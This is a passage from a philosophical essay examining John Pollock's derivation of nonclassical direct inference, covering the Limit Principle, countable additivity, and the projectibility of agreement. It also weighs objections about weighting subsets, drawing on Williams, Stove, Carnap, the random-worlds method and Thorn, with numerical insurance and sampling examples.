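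One repair is to add the missing connection as an axiom stating that the proportion of arrangements in an infinite set that agree is the limit of the corresponding proportions in its finite subsets. The Limit Principle then follows immediately. The axiom is plausible if we think of an infinite set as what larger and larger finite sets approach, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. Much like the 1990 argument, the later argument would also then rest on a premise no more certain than the principle it supports.

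Another repair specifies how to weigh infinite subsets. If we list the members of B in an order in which the frequency of A's approaches r, and toss a coin for each member to decide whether it goes into C, then by the strong law of large numbers the frequency of A's in C also approaches r with probability 1. This is a theorem about infinite subsets, but it depends on the order of the list and assumes that the A's and the other members of B have the same chance of getting into C. Whether we may assume equal chances is part of the larger question of whether every subset should count equally.

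Someone who distrusts both repairs could consider only large finite populations, where the theorem holds without them. The second-order probability would then be close to 1 but not equal to it. This restriction would be a problem for Pollock's account of probability, which starts from proportions among infinitely many possible cases.

### Why probability 1 leaves room for exceptions

If we grant the Limit Principle, the result for nomic probability follows quickly. Pollock treats a property as a set of pairs of possible worlds and objects, so proportions among the subsets of B are also proportions among its subproperties. We can therefore derive AGREE without the exotic axioms.

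In an infinite set, a property can have probability 1 without being certain, because some members may lack it. Pollock takes the probability that a real number is irrational (not a ratio of whole numbers) to be 1, although infinitely many real numbers, including 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, are rational. The perfect squares are a simpler case. There are infinitely many of them, but their share of the whole numbers approaches zero, falling from one in a thousand among the first million to one in a million among the first trillion.

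Agreement also has infinitely many exceptions. Every physically possible driver who has an accident on a Monday has an accident, so the probability of A given that subproperty of B is 1, not .07. The same is true of drivers who have an accident on a bridge or within a mile of home, and the list continues indefinitely.

We can't rely on a probability of 1 when we know that we are dealing with an exception. The probability that 2x is irrational, given that x is a real number, is 1. Given that x is a rational real number, it is 0. Standard probability theory defines the probability of P given Q as the probability of both divided by the probability of Q, which is undefined when Q has probability 0. Pollock instead takes conditional probabilities as basic, following Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. This allows him to use probabilities given a condition of probability 0, so further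 information can lower a probability that was 1.

### Countable additivity

The result holds for every margin above 0. It would be simpler to say that prob(A/C) is exactly r with probability 1, but that step requires countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of incompatible possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. The standard axioms Pollock adopts cover only finitely many possibilities at a time.

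We can sort the subproperties whose value is not exactly r by how much they differ from it. The first class contains those that differ by more than .1, the next those that differ by more than .01 but no more than .1, and so on. Each class has probability 0, so with countable additivity all these subproperties together would also have probability 0. This would not conflict with the finite result that exact agreement becomes rarer as sets grow, because a few extra A's do not change the proportion in an infinite set.

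Pollock declines to assume countable additivity. He says that most of the important writers on the foundations of probability, including Bruno de Finetti, Reichenbach and Savage, have questioned or rejected it, and he refers to a counterexample of his own that he finds compelling. His axioms also rule it out, because they give each member of an infinite set a zero share of that set. Under countable additivity, the shares of the individual whole numbers would have to add up to the share of the entire set of whole numbers, but they add up to 0 and the entire set has a share of 1.

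Rejecting the rule makes the Projection Principle harder to defend. On the grid of whole numbers, averaging by columns and averaging by rows gave contradictory results. Mathematicians usually use Fubini's theorem to show that the two orders agree, but its usual form assumes countable additivity. The proofs above average in only one order, so they avoid the contradiction. But for Projection to hold for infinite sets in general, Pollock needs either a restriction that rules out cases like the grid or a reason to prefer one order of averaging.

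## From nearly all properties to this one

Even if we grant the Limit Principle, the agreement result is about subproperties of B in general. An insurer wants to know about one of them, the property of being a young male driver in Maryland whose girlfriend is called Martha. Pollock uses the statistical syllogism to move from the general result to this single property. This is the rule by which we believe a newspaper report because most reports of its kind are true, and Pollock applies it here to properties.

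### Applying the statistical syllogism

Let X, Y and Z stand for any properties, and keep A, B and C for accidents, young male drivers in Maryland and girlfriends called Martha. For every margin δ above 0, the second-order probability is

prob( |prob(X/Z) − r| ≤ δ / X, Y, Z are subproperties of U & Z is a subproperty of Y & prob(X/Y) = r & prob(X/U) = a & prob(Y/U) = b & prob(Z/U) = c ) = 1.

This has the same form as the subset version of the finite theorem, with properties in place of sets and a probability of 1 in place of 1 − ε. An arrangement is now a choice of three properties that meets the conditions after the slash, and it agrees if it has the feature before the slash. The probability is 1 for all permitted values of a, b and c, so the insurer does not need to know them, but c must be above 0.

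The inference has three steps:

1. The probability that an arrangement agrees is 1.
2. The Maryland arrangement, with A for X, B for Y and B&C for Z, meets the conditions, and its r is .07.
3. We therefore have a defeasible reason to believe that the Maryland arrangement agrees, which means that prob(A/B&C) is within δ of .07.

This reason is as strong as the syllogism can provide, since its strength rises with the probability and no probability is higher than 1.

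Some people have objected to Pollock that they will make an inference like this only once, and asked why a general tendency should matter to them. He replies that "all cases are single cases". Someone who reasons this way in each case will tend to be right, and he thinks we cannot ask for a firmer guarantee from any defeasible rule.

The syllogism also requires agreement to be a projectible feature of arrangements, which Pollock assumes "without argument". Without some such restriction, we could use the same rule to reach the opposite conclusion. We can call an arrangement odd if it either fails to agree or is not the Maryland arrangement. Every arrangement other than the Maryland one is then odd. A single arrangement is a zero share of an infinite collection, so the probability that an arrangement is odd is 1. The syllogism then gives us a reason of maximum strength to believe that the Maryland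 arrangement is odd, which it can be only by failing to agree.

According to Pollock, we can construct a conflicting inference against any sensible use of the syllogism, so an unrestricted version would defeat itself. Agreement and oddness both have probability 1, so the mathematics alone gives no grounds for reasoning with one and not the other. The argument therefore relies on the assumption that agreement is projectible and oddness is not. Oddness is clearly contrived, and agreement does not look contrived, but we have only that impression to go on because nobody has a good analysis of projectibility.

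### Approximately r or exactly r

The conclusion so far is that prob(A/B&C) is within δ of .07, but under the rule we should expect it to be exactly .07. Pollock derives the exact value by repeating the inference for every δ > 0. He says that the resulting conclusions "jointly entail" it, and they do, because .07 is the only number within every such δ of .07.

However, the exact value follows only from infinitely many conclusions together, and a good reason for each of them may not be a good reason for all of them. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, we have an excellent reason to think that any given ticket will lose, but we can't conclude that they all will. The same problem arises even when each conclusion has probability 1, unless we also assume countable additivity, which Pollock declines to do. On his axioms, the proportion of whole numbers that are equal to any given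 number is zero. So if someone picks a whole number, each number has probability 1 of not being the one picked, and together these conclusions rule out every number.

The same thing could happen with agreement. An infinite list of properties could have accident rates of .07 + 1/2, .07 + 1/3, .07 + 1/4 and so on. All but finitely many of these rates are within any given margin of .07, so the probability of agreement is 1, yet none of them is exactly .07. The real subproperties of B are more varied than this, but a probability of 1 for every margin is compatible with a probability of 0 for an exact match.

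Pollock's theory of defeat helps only a little. As Koons (2013) summarises it in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a conclusion is undefeated if everything it immediately rests on is undefeated and everything that would defeat it is itself defeated. The conclusions about margins can all be true together, so we may accept each of them, unlike the conclusions about lottery tickets, which conflict with our knowledge that one ticket wins. But any reasoning we can finish uses finitely many margins, and one of those is the smallest. If we have accepted agreement to within .01, .001 and .0001, we can conclude only that the accident rate is between .0699 and .0701.

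In large finite populations, the exact conclusion is usually false because exact agreement becomes rarer as the sets grow. Only about 5 per cent of the 500-member subsets of 1,000 objects agreed exactly. The statistical syllogism would therefore support the belief that a particular subset does not match exactly.

Infinite sets need not follow this pattern. If we choose an infinite subset by tossing a coin for each member, as in one of the repairs to the Limit Principle, exact agreement has probability 1. But that result depends on the ordinary theory of coin tossing, which assumes countable additivity. So Pollock's premises support only the approximate conclusion.

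We lose very little by keeping to the approximate conclusion. Suppose an accident costs an insurer 20,000 dollars on average. At a rate of .07, the expected cost per driver is 1,400 dollars a year, and an error of .0001 in the rate changes it by 2 dollars. When we multiply many estimated probabilities, the error in the product is never larger than the sum of the errors in its factors. A product of 300 estimates is therefore within .01 of the right value if each estimate is within .00003, and we can choose δ to be that small.

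We lose conclusions that depend on exact equality. If a regulator required special insurance for any group with an accident rate above .07, we could not tell from the approximate conclusion whether the boyfriends of Marthas needed it.

### The equivalence with independence

Statistical independence is an exact equality of this kind, and Pollock uses it to argue that most people who work with probabilities are already committed to his rule. His argument relies on the equivalence noted at the start, that if prob(C/B) is above 0, then prob(A/B&C) = prob(A/B) if and only if A and C are independent relative to B.

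If prob(A/B&C) equals prob(A/B), substituting one for the other in the multiplication rule gives the equation for independence. Dividing that equation by prob(C/B) gives back the equality.

We can divide only if prob(C/B) is not 0. Pollock left this condition out in 2007 and added it in the shorter version of the manuscript. Without it, independence does not guarantee the equality. Among the real numbers, being irrational and being rational count as independent, because the probability of being both is 0, and so is the product of their separate probabilities, 1 × 0. But the probability that a rational number is irrational is 0, while the equality would require it to be 1.

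Pollock's example of default independence concerns the Xian, a fictional Chinese car. Suppose that 85 per cent of Xians have power door locks and that 33 per cent come from a certain plant. A Xian with both properties has a .3 probability of a defective lock, and any other Xian has a .01 probability. Most of us would multiply .33 by .85 and conclude that about 28 per cent of Xians have both properties. The overall probability of a defective lock is then .3 × .28 + .01 × .72, or about .09.

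By the equivalence, we have assumed that 85 per cent of the cars from that plant have power locks, just as 85 per cent of all Xians do. This is nonclassical direct inference, with the plant in place of the girlfriend. Anyone who accepts the answer of .09 but rejects the rule is therefore inconsistent. They could give up the answer, but the probability calculus alone shows only that between about 6 and 11 per cent of Xians have a defective lock.

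The argument is weaker against someone who treats independence as an approximation. If prob(A/B&C) is within δ of prob(A/B), then prob(A&C/B) is within δ × prob(C/B) of the value independence would give it, so the error is no larger than δ. Inferring prob(A/B&C) from prob(A&C/B) means dividing the error by prob(C/B), so a small error can become a large one when prob(C/B) is small.

In the earlier example, 200 of 100,000 drivers (.2 per cent) had a girlfriend called Martha. If having such a girlfriend is independent of having an accident, the probability that a driver has both is .07 × .002, or .00014. If this figure could be off by just .0001, the accident rate among boyfriends of Marthas could be anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent. So someone can accept independence as a very good approximation for joint probabilities and still be committed to almost nothing about the accident rate within a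 rare group.

### From drivers in general to Tom

The insurer also has to quote Tom a premium, which requires a singular probability. Pollock obtains one by treating Tom as the narrowest possible group. Let K be the conjunction of everything an agent is warranted in believing, meaning everything they would be justified in believing if they could do all the relevant reasoning. (In 2007 K was everything the agent knows.) Pollock takes the physically possible worlds in which K is true and defines PROB(P) as the share of them in which P is also true. He calls this a "mixed physical/epistemic probability" because K changes when the agent learns something new, and PROB(P) may change with it.

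Let a be an individual and F a property, such as Tom and having an accident this year. Pollock proves that

PROB(Fa) = prob(Fx/x = a & K).

The right-hand side is a generic probability, although only one individual can satisfy its reference property. The proof uses the Crossproduct Principle. Physically possible cases are pairs of a world and an object, so the cases in which x = a and K is true are the pairs ⟨w, a⟩ where w is a K-world. Of these, the cases in which x is also F are the pairs where a is F in w. By that principle, the proportion of the first set of pairs that belongs to the second is the proportion of K-worlds in which a is F, multiplied by the proportion of {a} that belongs to {a}. The first factor is PROB(Fa) and the second is 1.

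We can't estimate prob(Fx/x = a & K) by collecting statistics, since there is only one Tom. But we can apply nonclassical direct inference to it:

1. Let G be being a twenty-year-old male driver in Maryland, with prob(F/G) = .07.
2. K includes the information that Tom is a G, so anything that is Tom in a world where K is true is a G. "x = a & K" is therefore a subproperty of G.
3. By nonclassical direct inference, we may expect prob(Fx/x = a & K) to be .07.
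4. This probability is PROB(Fa), so we may expect the probability that Tom has an accident to be .07.

In classical direct inference, the probability we want belongs to a property that includes everything we know about Tom, and we estimate it from the probability for a broader property. This is how Pollock's derivation explains why Reichenbach's rule can be reasonable.

The same method works between singular probabilities. If the probability of P given Q is r, we may expect the probability of P given Q and R to be r too. Pollock compares his singular probabilities with those of Rudolf Carnap, who also defined the probability of a proposition as a proportion of possibilities. Carnap wanted logic alone to determine the weight of each possibility, whereas Pollock's proportions depend on the actual nomic probabilities, which we have to discover by observation.

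### When a property has a zero share

Being Tom is far rarer than having a girlfriend called Martha, and its share of the reference property may be zero. Suppose, to keep the calculation simple, that there are infinitely many possible drivers and that each of them drives in every physically possible world. The cases of G are then the pairs of a world and a driver. By the Crossproduct Principle, the share of these cases that involve Tom in a K-world is the share of worlds in which K is true, multiplied by Tom's share of the possible drivers. Any single member's share of an infinite set is zero, so the product is 0.

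The finite theorem does not cover such a property, because it applies only when c, the subset's share of U, is above 0. The number of objects that guarantees agreement, 1/(4cεδ²), grows without limit as c approaches 0.

In the shorter manuscript, Pollock states the rule without fixing any shares, but this does not help. Nearly all subsets contain about half of the members of G, so those with a zero share are among the exceptions that a probability of 1 allows.

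We can still extend the counting argument to many subsets of this kind, because agreement depends on how many members a subset has, not on what share of the set it contains. Suppose 60 per cent of a set's members are A's. If the set has 10,000 members, the percentage of A's is within 5 points of 60 in about 74 per cent of its 100-member subsets. If the set has a million members, the same is true of about 99.9 per cent of its 1,000-member subsets. Agreement is more common in the second case, even though each subset contains only 0.1 per cent of the set, compared with 1 per cent in the first.

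An infinite version works the same way. Suppose we list the members of G in an order in which the frequency of accidents approaches .07, and select the nth member with probability 1/√n, independently of the others. On average, we select about 2,000 of the first million members and 2 million of the first trillion, so the selected share approaches zero. But with probability 1, we still select infinitely many members, and the frequency of accidents among them also approaches .07. Pollock could add a theorem about subsets that grow while their share approaches zero. His existing theorem cannot cover them, because its constraints fix proportions.

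Such a theorem would still be about nearly all sparse subsets, and the set of cases that involve Tom is a very unusual subset because its members all involve the same person. Imagine 100 people, each of whom exists in 100 worlds, which makes 10,000 cases. Suppose seven of the people have a certain trait in every world and the others never have it, so 7 per cent of the cases have the trait. In about 97 per cent of all 100-member subsets of the cases, the share with the trait is within 5 points of 7 per cent. But among the 100 cases of any one person, the share is always 0 or 100 per cent. Singular probabilities depend on exactly these single-person subsets, and there are only 100 of them out of more than 10^241.

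Blood groups might be an example. A person's genes determine their blood group, and some philosophers would say that nobody could have had completely different genes. If Tom has the same blood group in every possible world, then on Pollock's definition the probability that he has group B is either 0 or 1. If 10 per cent of people have group B and we don't know Tom's group, classical direct inference gives .1, which is certain to be wrong for Tom, as it would be for everyone else.

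Pollock considers a general form of this worry, which is that the cases that interest us tend to be highly structured and so might all be exceptions. He answers that the probability of this is 0 "without further specification of the structure" of those cases. But singular probabilities do give a further specification, since each concerns a single individual. Pollock could say that we must withdraw the inference once we realise that the trait is fixed. But then a doctor who had not yet tested Tom's blood could say only that the probability is 0 or 1, when the useful figure would be .1. Accidents suit the theory better, because Tom crashes in some possible worlds and not in others. Even so, how often he crashes depends on how carefully he drives, which may differ from the average.

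## Whether every subset should count equally

The main objection to Pollock's derivation is that the principle of agreement gives each subset equal weight, but people do not choose the properties they ask about evenly from all the subsets. They ask about home towns, blood groups and perhaps girlfriends' names, and never about most of the ways to divide up Maryland's drivers. If nearly all subsets have some feature, we have good reason to expect it in a subset picked at random, but a property like "has a girlfriend called Martha" is not picked at random.

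The properties we can describe pick out only a tiny minority of subsets. A set of 1,000 objects has about 10^301 subsets. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are fewer than 10^148 descriptions of up to 100 characters, so even if each picked out a different subset, they would cover less than 1 subset in 10^153. If 60 per cent of the objects are A's, the proportion of A's differs from 60 per cent by more than 5 percentage points in about one subset in a thousand. That makes roughly 10^298 exceptions, more than enough to include every subset that can be described in up to 100 characters.

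Pollock's answer that the probability of the interesting cases all being exceptions is 0 does not help here. He gets this figure by considering an arbitrary set of cases, which counts all sets of cases equally. Someone who doubts that we should count subsets equally has no reason to accept the same assumption about sets of subsets.

Elsewhere Pollock admits that we do not choose properties at random. Under his Indifference Principle, we should expect prob(F/G) to be .5 when we know nothing about F and G. He says this would be reasonable if we chose F at random. But he says we usually ask about prob(F/G) because we suspect a connection, so the principle hardly ever applies to cases that interest us. Direct inference has a similar problem. An insurer is more likely to investigate drivers who have taken an advanced course than drivers whose girlfriends are named Martha, because it expects those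 who took the course to have a different accident rate. Pollock also concedes that some exceptions to his rule are basic statistical laws, which nobody could predict from other probabilities. Scientists look for the properties that occur in such laws, so the properties they name probably yield exceptions far more often than randomly chosen ones would.

### Pollock's reply about uniform distributions

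A uniform distribution gives every possibility the same probability. Pollock reports that people sometimes accuse him of assuming one without admitting it. He replies, "I gave the proof. Where is the gap supposed to be?" He thinks it makes no sense to talk of uniform distributions in connection with proportions or generic probabilities. He suspects that his critics are thinking of random variables, which are functions that assign a value to each member of a population.

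The reply is correct about the finite theorem. In the set of ten objects, 240 of the 252 five-member subsets were within 20 points of 60 per cent, however likely anyone is to pick each one. But Pollock wants to use the theorem to form a belief about one subset. If somebody had a 90 per cent chance of picking a particular subset of five A's, the chance of agreement would be at most 10 per cent. When we apply the statistical syllogism, we treat 240/252 as the strength of our reason for expecting agreement, just as we would if each subset had a 1 in 252 chance. We therefore give the subsets equal weight when we apply the syllogism, after the proof is complete. With infinite sets we have to choose the weights earlier, because we cannot count infinite subsets.

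Pollock could accept this and still deny that he assumes anything about how people choose properties. He takes the syllogism as basic, and it does not require the case to be chosen at random. Information about how someone chose the case matters only if it gives us a reason to doubt the conclusion. So the dispute is about whether we may ignore the method of selection when we know nothing about its effects.

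### How the result depends on the weights

Suppose that 60 per cent of a very large set are A's, and consider its subsets with 100 members. If every subset has the same weight, about 97 per cent of the weight is on subsets that are within 10 points of 60 per cent, meaning they have from 50 to 70 A's. We could instead give the same weight to every number of A's from 0 to 100, and divide it equally among the subsets with that number. Then only about 21 per cent of the weight is on subsets with from 50 to 70 A's, because that range includes 21 of the 101 numbers.

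| How we assign the weights | Average share of A's | Weight within 10 points of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to every subset | 60% | 97% |
| Equally to every number of A's | 50% | 21% |
| Half to subsets with 40 A's, half to subsets with 80 | 60% | 0% |

Giving equal weight to every number of A's may seem strange for two reasons. It gives a subset with 20 A's nearly 300 trillion times as much weight as one with 60, because far fewer subsets have 20. It also moves the average to 50 per cent, which ignores the composition of the whole set. But keeping the average at 60 per cent is not enough to secure agreement, since the last row does so and still has no agreement at all.

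The similarity of a subset's members to each other matters because the earlier proof depended on how often two members are both A's. If every subset has the same weight and the whole set is very large, this happens about 36 per cent of the time (.6 × .6). Suppose we give more weight to subsets of similar things, so that this figure rises to 37.2 per cent while the average share of A's stays at 60 per cent. The standard deviation of the share of A's in 100-member subsets then rises from about 5 percentage points to about 12. For subsets of 10,000 members, it is about 11 points, compared with half a point under equal weights, and it stays at about 11 however large the subsets become.

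With this small change, the limit Pollock relies on no longer holds. We should expect such a change, since people usually name properties that group similar things together. Drivers from the same town share roads and weather, and even a girlfriend's name may be a clue to a driver's age or background.

### An earlier argument from counting samples

Two earlier philosophers used the same mathematics to answer David Hume, who had argued that we cannot justify induction, the inference from what we have observed to what we have not. Donald Williams gave his answer in *The Ground of Induction* (1947), and David Stove defended and improved it in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). *Probability and arguments* (Peden 2021) traces John Maynard Keynes's influence on both men. Keynes regarded probability as a logical relation between evidence and a hypothesis.

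*Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (Campbell and Franklin 2004) illustrates the argument with ravens. Suppose we have seen 1,000 ravens, 95 per cent of them black. Williams imagines a "hyper-population" whose members are all the possible samples of 1,000 ravens. Nearly all of these samples contain about the same share of black birds as the whole raven population. Our sample probably does too, so we may conclude that about 95 per cent of all ravens are black.

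In Stove's version, as reconstructed in *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, at least 99 per cent of all samples of 250,000 are within one percentage point of the population. Chebyshev's inequality gives exactly this bound, since 1/(4 × 250,000 × .01²) is .01. Williams and Stove reason from a sample to a population, and Pollock from a population to a part of it, but all three expect a particular subset to be typical because most subsets are.

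Critics soon objected to Williams that we need to know how the sample was obtained. In 1948 Alice Ambrose asked for an assurance that every sample was equally likely, and Marcus Giaquinto raised the same objection against Stove in 1987. Suppose many ravens are not black, but they live in remote places and observers mistake them for other birds. Most possible samples would still match the population, but the ones we collect would not.

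Campbell and Franklin reply that having no reason to think a sample biased is enough, and that we don't need to know it is unbiased. If a barrel holds 99 red balls and one of another colour, and we decide to take ball number 85, our method is not random, since it would produce the same ball every time. We may still expect a red ball if we know nothing special about number 85. We may not expect one if a dog picks the ball and we know someone has trained it to avoid red. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, because someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid any other colour.

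They make the same point about farming experiments. Someone who compares two kinds of seed should assign them to plots at random, because soil often varies across a field. Nobody randomises the colour of the seed packets, although seeds from blue packets could conceivably grow faster. In each case, we use what we already know about the world to decide which differences to worry about.

Their most general argument is that people who insist on randomness reason in the same way themselves. These people infer that a large sample probably matches the population because it was chosen by a randomised method and most large samples chosen that way match. Without the references to the method, the inference has the same form, and the claim that most large samples match is a mathematical truth.

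The form is the same, but the premises concern different things. If the method is random, most of the samples it would produce match. If we know nothing about the method, it might produce only samples from the small minority that do not. Campbell and Franklin say we should expect the samples a method can produce to be like samples in general until we learn otherwise. This is itself a nonclassical direct inference, from the share of all large samples that match to the share that match among large samples obtained in a certain way. Their defence may be correct, but it cannot independently support Pollock's rule.

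It is also hard to say what "equally likely" should mean here. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with 999 white balls and, in a separate compartment, one black ball. Someone is about to draw from that compartment. If the balls were numbered by drawing numbers from a hat, her ball would be equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000, but it would certainly be black. The inference that she will probably draw a white ball works if the numbering lists all the white balls before the black one and she has excellent reasons to think that every number is equally likely. For Stove's purposes, we would have to list all the matching samples first and have excellent reasons to think that ours could equally well be anywhere on the list. With such reasons, we would hardly need the rest of the argument.

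### What we learn by looking at the sample

In *The Hole in the Ground of Induction* (1996), Patrick Maher criticised a different step. A sample that is likely to match its population before we look at it may not be likely to match once we know what it contains. That depends on how probable each possible population was to begin with.

Suppose, for example, that in 99 of every 100 barrels a factory fills, half the balls are red, and in the other barrel 70 per cent are. We pick a barrel at random and draw 100 balls at random from it. Say that the sample matches the barrel if their percentages of red balls are within 10 points of each other. For either kind of barrel, the chance of a match is at least 96 per cent. But if we draw 64 red balls, the sample matches only if it came from one of the rare 70 per cent barrels. A rare barrel is about 23 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce this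 result, but ordinary barrels are 99 times as common. So the probability that our sample matches is 23/(23 + 99), or about 19 per cent.

Campbell answered Maher in a 2001 paper, *Fixing a Hole in the Ground of Induction*. Campbell's later paper with Franklin does not discuss Maher, but its general principle applies to the barrels, because what we know about the factory gives us reason to think this sample is unrepresentative. The problem is harder when we know nothing about where the population came from. Then we must either assign probabilities to the possible populations without evidence or explain why we don't need those probabilities.

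Pollock avoids this difficulty because he starts with a known figure for the population, so he does not need to know how probable it was that Maryland's young drivers would have an accident rate of .07. But the objection about selection still applies to him, because he has to decide how to weigh the subsets.

### Carnap's two ways of counting

Carnap, who wanted logic alone to fix the weights, faced the same choice. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he distinguished state descriptions, which give the properties of each individual, from structure descriptions, which give only the number of individuals with each combination of properties. With three ravens that may or may not be black, there are eight state descriptions but only four structure descriptions, for none, one, two or three black ravens.

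If all eight state descriptions have the same probability, seeing two black ravens teaches us nothing about the third. It is black in one of the two remaining state descriptions, so the probability that it is black is still 1/2. If the four structure descriptions have the same probability, the probability that all three ravens are black is 1/4. The probability that exactly two are black is also 1/4, but this can happen in three equally probable ways, so the probability that the first two are black and the third is not is only 1/12. After we see two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. Carnap preferred to give structure descriptions equal probability because this allows us to learn from experience.

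Counting state descriptions equally and counting structure descriptions equally are also the two main ways of weighing subsets in the table. Suppose we describe a very large population by two properties, A and C, and we know that 60 per cent of its members are A's and 100 of its members are C's. Each state description then specifies which members are A's and which are C's. If we count the state descriptions equally, there is a 97 per cent probability that the share of A's among the C's is within 10 points of 60 per cent. The structure descriptions differ only in how many of the 100 C's are A's. If we count them equally, each number from 0 to 100 has the same probability, so the probability that the share is within 10 points of 60 per cent is 21 per cent.

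If we count state descriptions equally, we can expect unexamined groups to resemble the whole population, but we cannot learn about them from samples. Counting structure descriptions equally lets us learn from samples but removes the reason to expect agreement. Pollock thinks Carnap's search for the right measure met an "insurmountable problem". Pollock takes his own starting figure of .07 from observation, but when he uses it to infer a figure for a narrower group, he counts in the way that corresponds to state descriptions.

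Franklin, in *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, is less pessimistic about assigning probabilities without evidence. He argues that some assignments are more reasonable than others on logical grounds, that our initial probabilities are often imprecise or of little weight, and that many disagreements about them come from differences in background information. His second point works well when a large body of evidence can outweigh the starting assumptions, but it helps less with the boyfriends of Marthas, for whom we have no accident figures.

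### Counting possible worlds

Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, deliberately adopt equal counting. Their "random-worlds method" treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely. Roughly, we take a finite number of individuals, count the worlds that fit everything we know, and calculate the share in which a given statement is true. We then find the value this share approaches as the number of individuals grows.

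Direct inference follows from this method. If we know that 7 per cent of drivers have an accident and that Tom is a driver, then Tom has an accident in 7 per cent of the worlds that fit our knowledge, because nothing we know distinguishes him from the other drivers. The method also supports something very like Pollock's rule. *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy* describes a "concentration phenomenon", in which most worlds are very similar in certain respects. This lets us add statistical statements that are almost certainly true, even though they do not follow logically from what we know, and use them in further direct inferences.

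The drawback is the one Carnap found in counting state descriptions. Suppose we observe 50 boyfriends of Marthas and 25 of them have an accident. If all worlds count equally, the probability that the next one has an accident is still about .07. If we instead give equal weight to every possible number of accidents in the group, the probability is (25 + 1)/(50 + 2), or .5, which is much more sensible.

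Pollock's second-order probabilities have the same feature. However many boyfriends of Marthas we observe, they are a zero share of all the possible ones, so nearly all the subsets that include them still have an accident rate close to .07. Pollock would not accept .07 as an estimate. His separate theory of statistical induction would make the sample a reason to expect a rate near .5. But counting every subset equally still seems to favour .07 after we have looked at the sample, so he needs some other reason to prefer .5.

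Thorn also notes that Pollock's later theory resembles random worlds. In both, the results can depend on how we represent the problem, which he finds particularly clear in Pollock's indifference principles. For instance, we should expect half of the balls to be white if we divide them into white ones and others, but a third if we divide them into white, red and blue ones. The principle of agreement is less sensitive to this because it starts with a known proportion of A's, but its results still depend on what we count. If accidents are concentrated in a few towns, we may get different results from counting subsets of drivers than from counting subsets of towns.

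### A defence that does not count subsets

Thorn justifies direct inference differently, by the accuracy of the beliefs it gives us. He supposes that we have to assign each member of a population a probability of having some property, and that we can sort the members into groups but can't distinguish between members of the same group. He calls a policy for assigning these probabilities "principled" if it assigns the same probability to every member of a group. He measures accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which people expect to score best by reporting the probabilities they believe.

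Thorn proves that no principled policy has a better total score than assigning each member the frequency in its group. Squared error is a simple example of such a score. Suppose that 7 of 100 drivers have an accident and we assign each of the 100 the same probability q of having one. The total squared error is 7(1 − q)² + 93q². It is lowest at q = .07, where it is 6.51. At .05 it is 6.55, and at .5 it is 25.

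The same calculation explains the preference for narrower classes. Suppose 50 of the drivers live in a city, where 6 have an accident, and 50 live in the country, where 1 does. If we assign .12 to the city drivers and .02 to the country drivers, the total error falls from 6.51 to 6.26. Someone might object that certain drivers matter more, perhaps because we are more likely to meet them. Thorn answers that we already sort drivers into groups by any sign that would let us recognise these drivers, and that his result holds within every group.

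None of this requires choosing drivers at random or weighting subsets equally. But Thorn's theorem applies only when we know the frequencies in the relevant groups, and for boyfriends of Marthas we don't. For such groups, he proposes treating the group as one of a collection of subsets of the wider class and estimating the frequency in it by direct inference. This again raises the question of why the group should be typical of those subsets.

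An argument from accuracy still gives some support for using .07. Suppose we sort all the drivers by their girlfriends' names, with a separate group for those who have no girlfriend. However the accidents are distributed, the average of the groups' rates, weighted by size, must be .07. If we have to use the same estimate for every group, .07 therefore has the lowest average squared error. An insurer that charges everyone 1,400 dollars will cover its expected costs overall, even if half of the drivers are in groups with a rate of .02 and the other half are in groups with a rate of .12.

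In that case, though, the estimate is 5 points too low or 5 points too high for every group. The argument gives the insurer a reason to use .07 for all the names when it cannot tell them apart, but no reason to believe that the rate for Martha is close to .07, which is what we should expect under Pollock's rule.

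## Checking for information that blocks the inference

Before relying on nonclassical direct inference, we have to check what else we know. Pollock's principle for deciding which information matters is that an inference based on more information defeats one based on only part of that information.

The principle comes from the statistical syllogism, under which more specific information about a case can undercut a conclusion by making it less probable. Here the case is an arrangement of properties. If we know only that the accident rate among B's is .07, the probability that a subproperty of B has a rate close to .07 is 1. If we learn another fact about how the properties are related, we add it to the conditions and count the arrangements again. The probability of a rate close to .07 may then fall to 0, because the arrangements that meet all the conditions can be a zero share of those that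 meet the original ones. Usually the new count also yields a definite value, which replaces .07. If that value is again .07, the extra information was irrelevant and the inference stands.

### Figures for a class in between

The simplest defeater is a figure for a class between the wide class and the narrow one. Suppose young male drivers in Maryland have an accident rate of .07, those who live in Baltimore have a rate of .12, and we want the rate for those who live in Baltimore and have a girlfriend called Martha. We could start from either figure, but the counting theorem supports .12 because this last group consists entirely of Baltimore drivers. Drivers in the rest of Maryland therefore make no difference.

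In general, if C is a subproperty of D, D is a subproperty of B, and prob(A/D) differs from prob(A/B), we should expect prob(A/C) to equal prob(A/D). Pollock calls this subproperty defeat.

The figures in Pollock's own example about vertebrates cannot all be true. He supposes that 15 per cent of vertebrates are more than a year old, that 80 per cent of vertebrates are fish, and that 20 per cent of aquatic animals are more than a year old. In 2009 he concludes from these figures that .2 × .8, or 16 per cent, of vertebrates are fish more than a year old, but only 15 per cent of all vertebrates are supposed to be that old. Counting shrimps and squid as aquatic animals would remove the contradiction, but then not all aquatic animals would be vertebrates and the rule would not apply.

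Consistent figures are easy to find. Suppose that 30 per cent of vertebrates are over a year old, 60 per cent are aquatic, and 40 per cent of the aquatic ones are over a year old. Then of 1,000 vertebrates, 600 are aquatic. Of those, 240 are over a year old, as are 60 of the other 400. All fish are aquatic, so we should expect 40 per cent of fish to be over a year old, rather than 30. If half of all vertebrates are fish, we should expect 200 of the 1,000 to be fish over a year old. We would expect only 150 if we assumed that being a fish and being over a year old were independent among all vertebrates.

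When several classes with known figures are nested, the figure for the narrowest takes precedence, as in Reichenbach's rule. If researchers find that a medicine causes a side effect in 5 per cent of patients but in 40 per cent of those with a certain gene, 40 per cent becomes the default for every narrower group of patients with the gene. Pollock argues from this that most failures of a default are predictable. Nobody could have inferred the figure for the gene in advance, but once we have it, we can expect the old default of 5 per cent to fail for all these narrower groups too.

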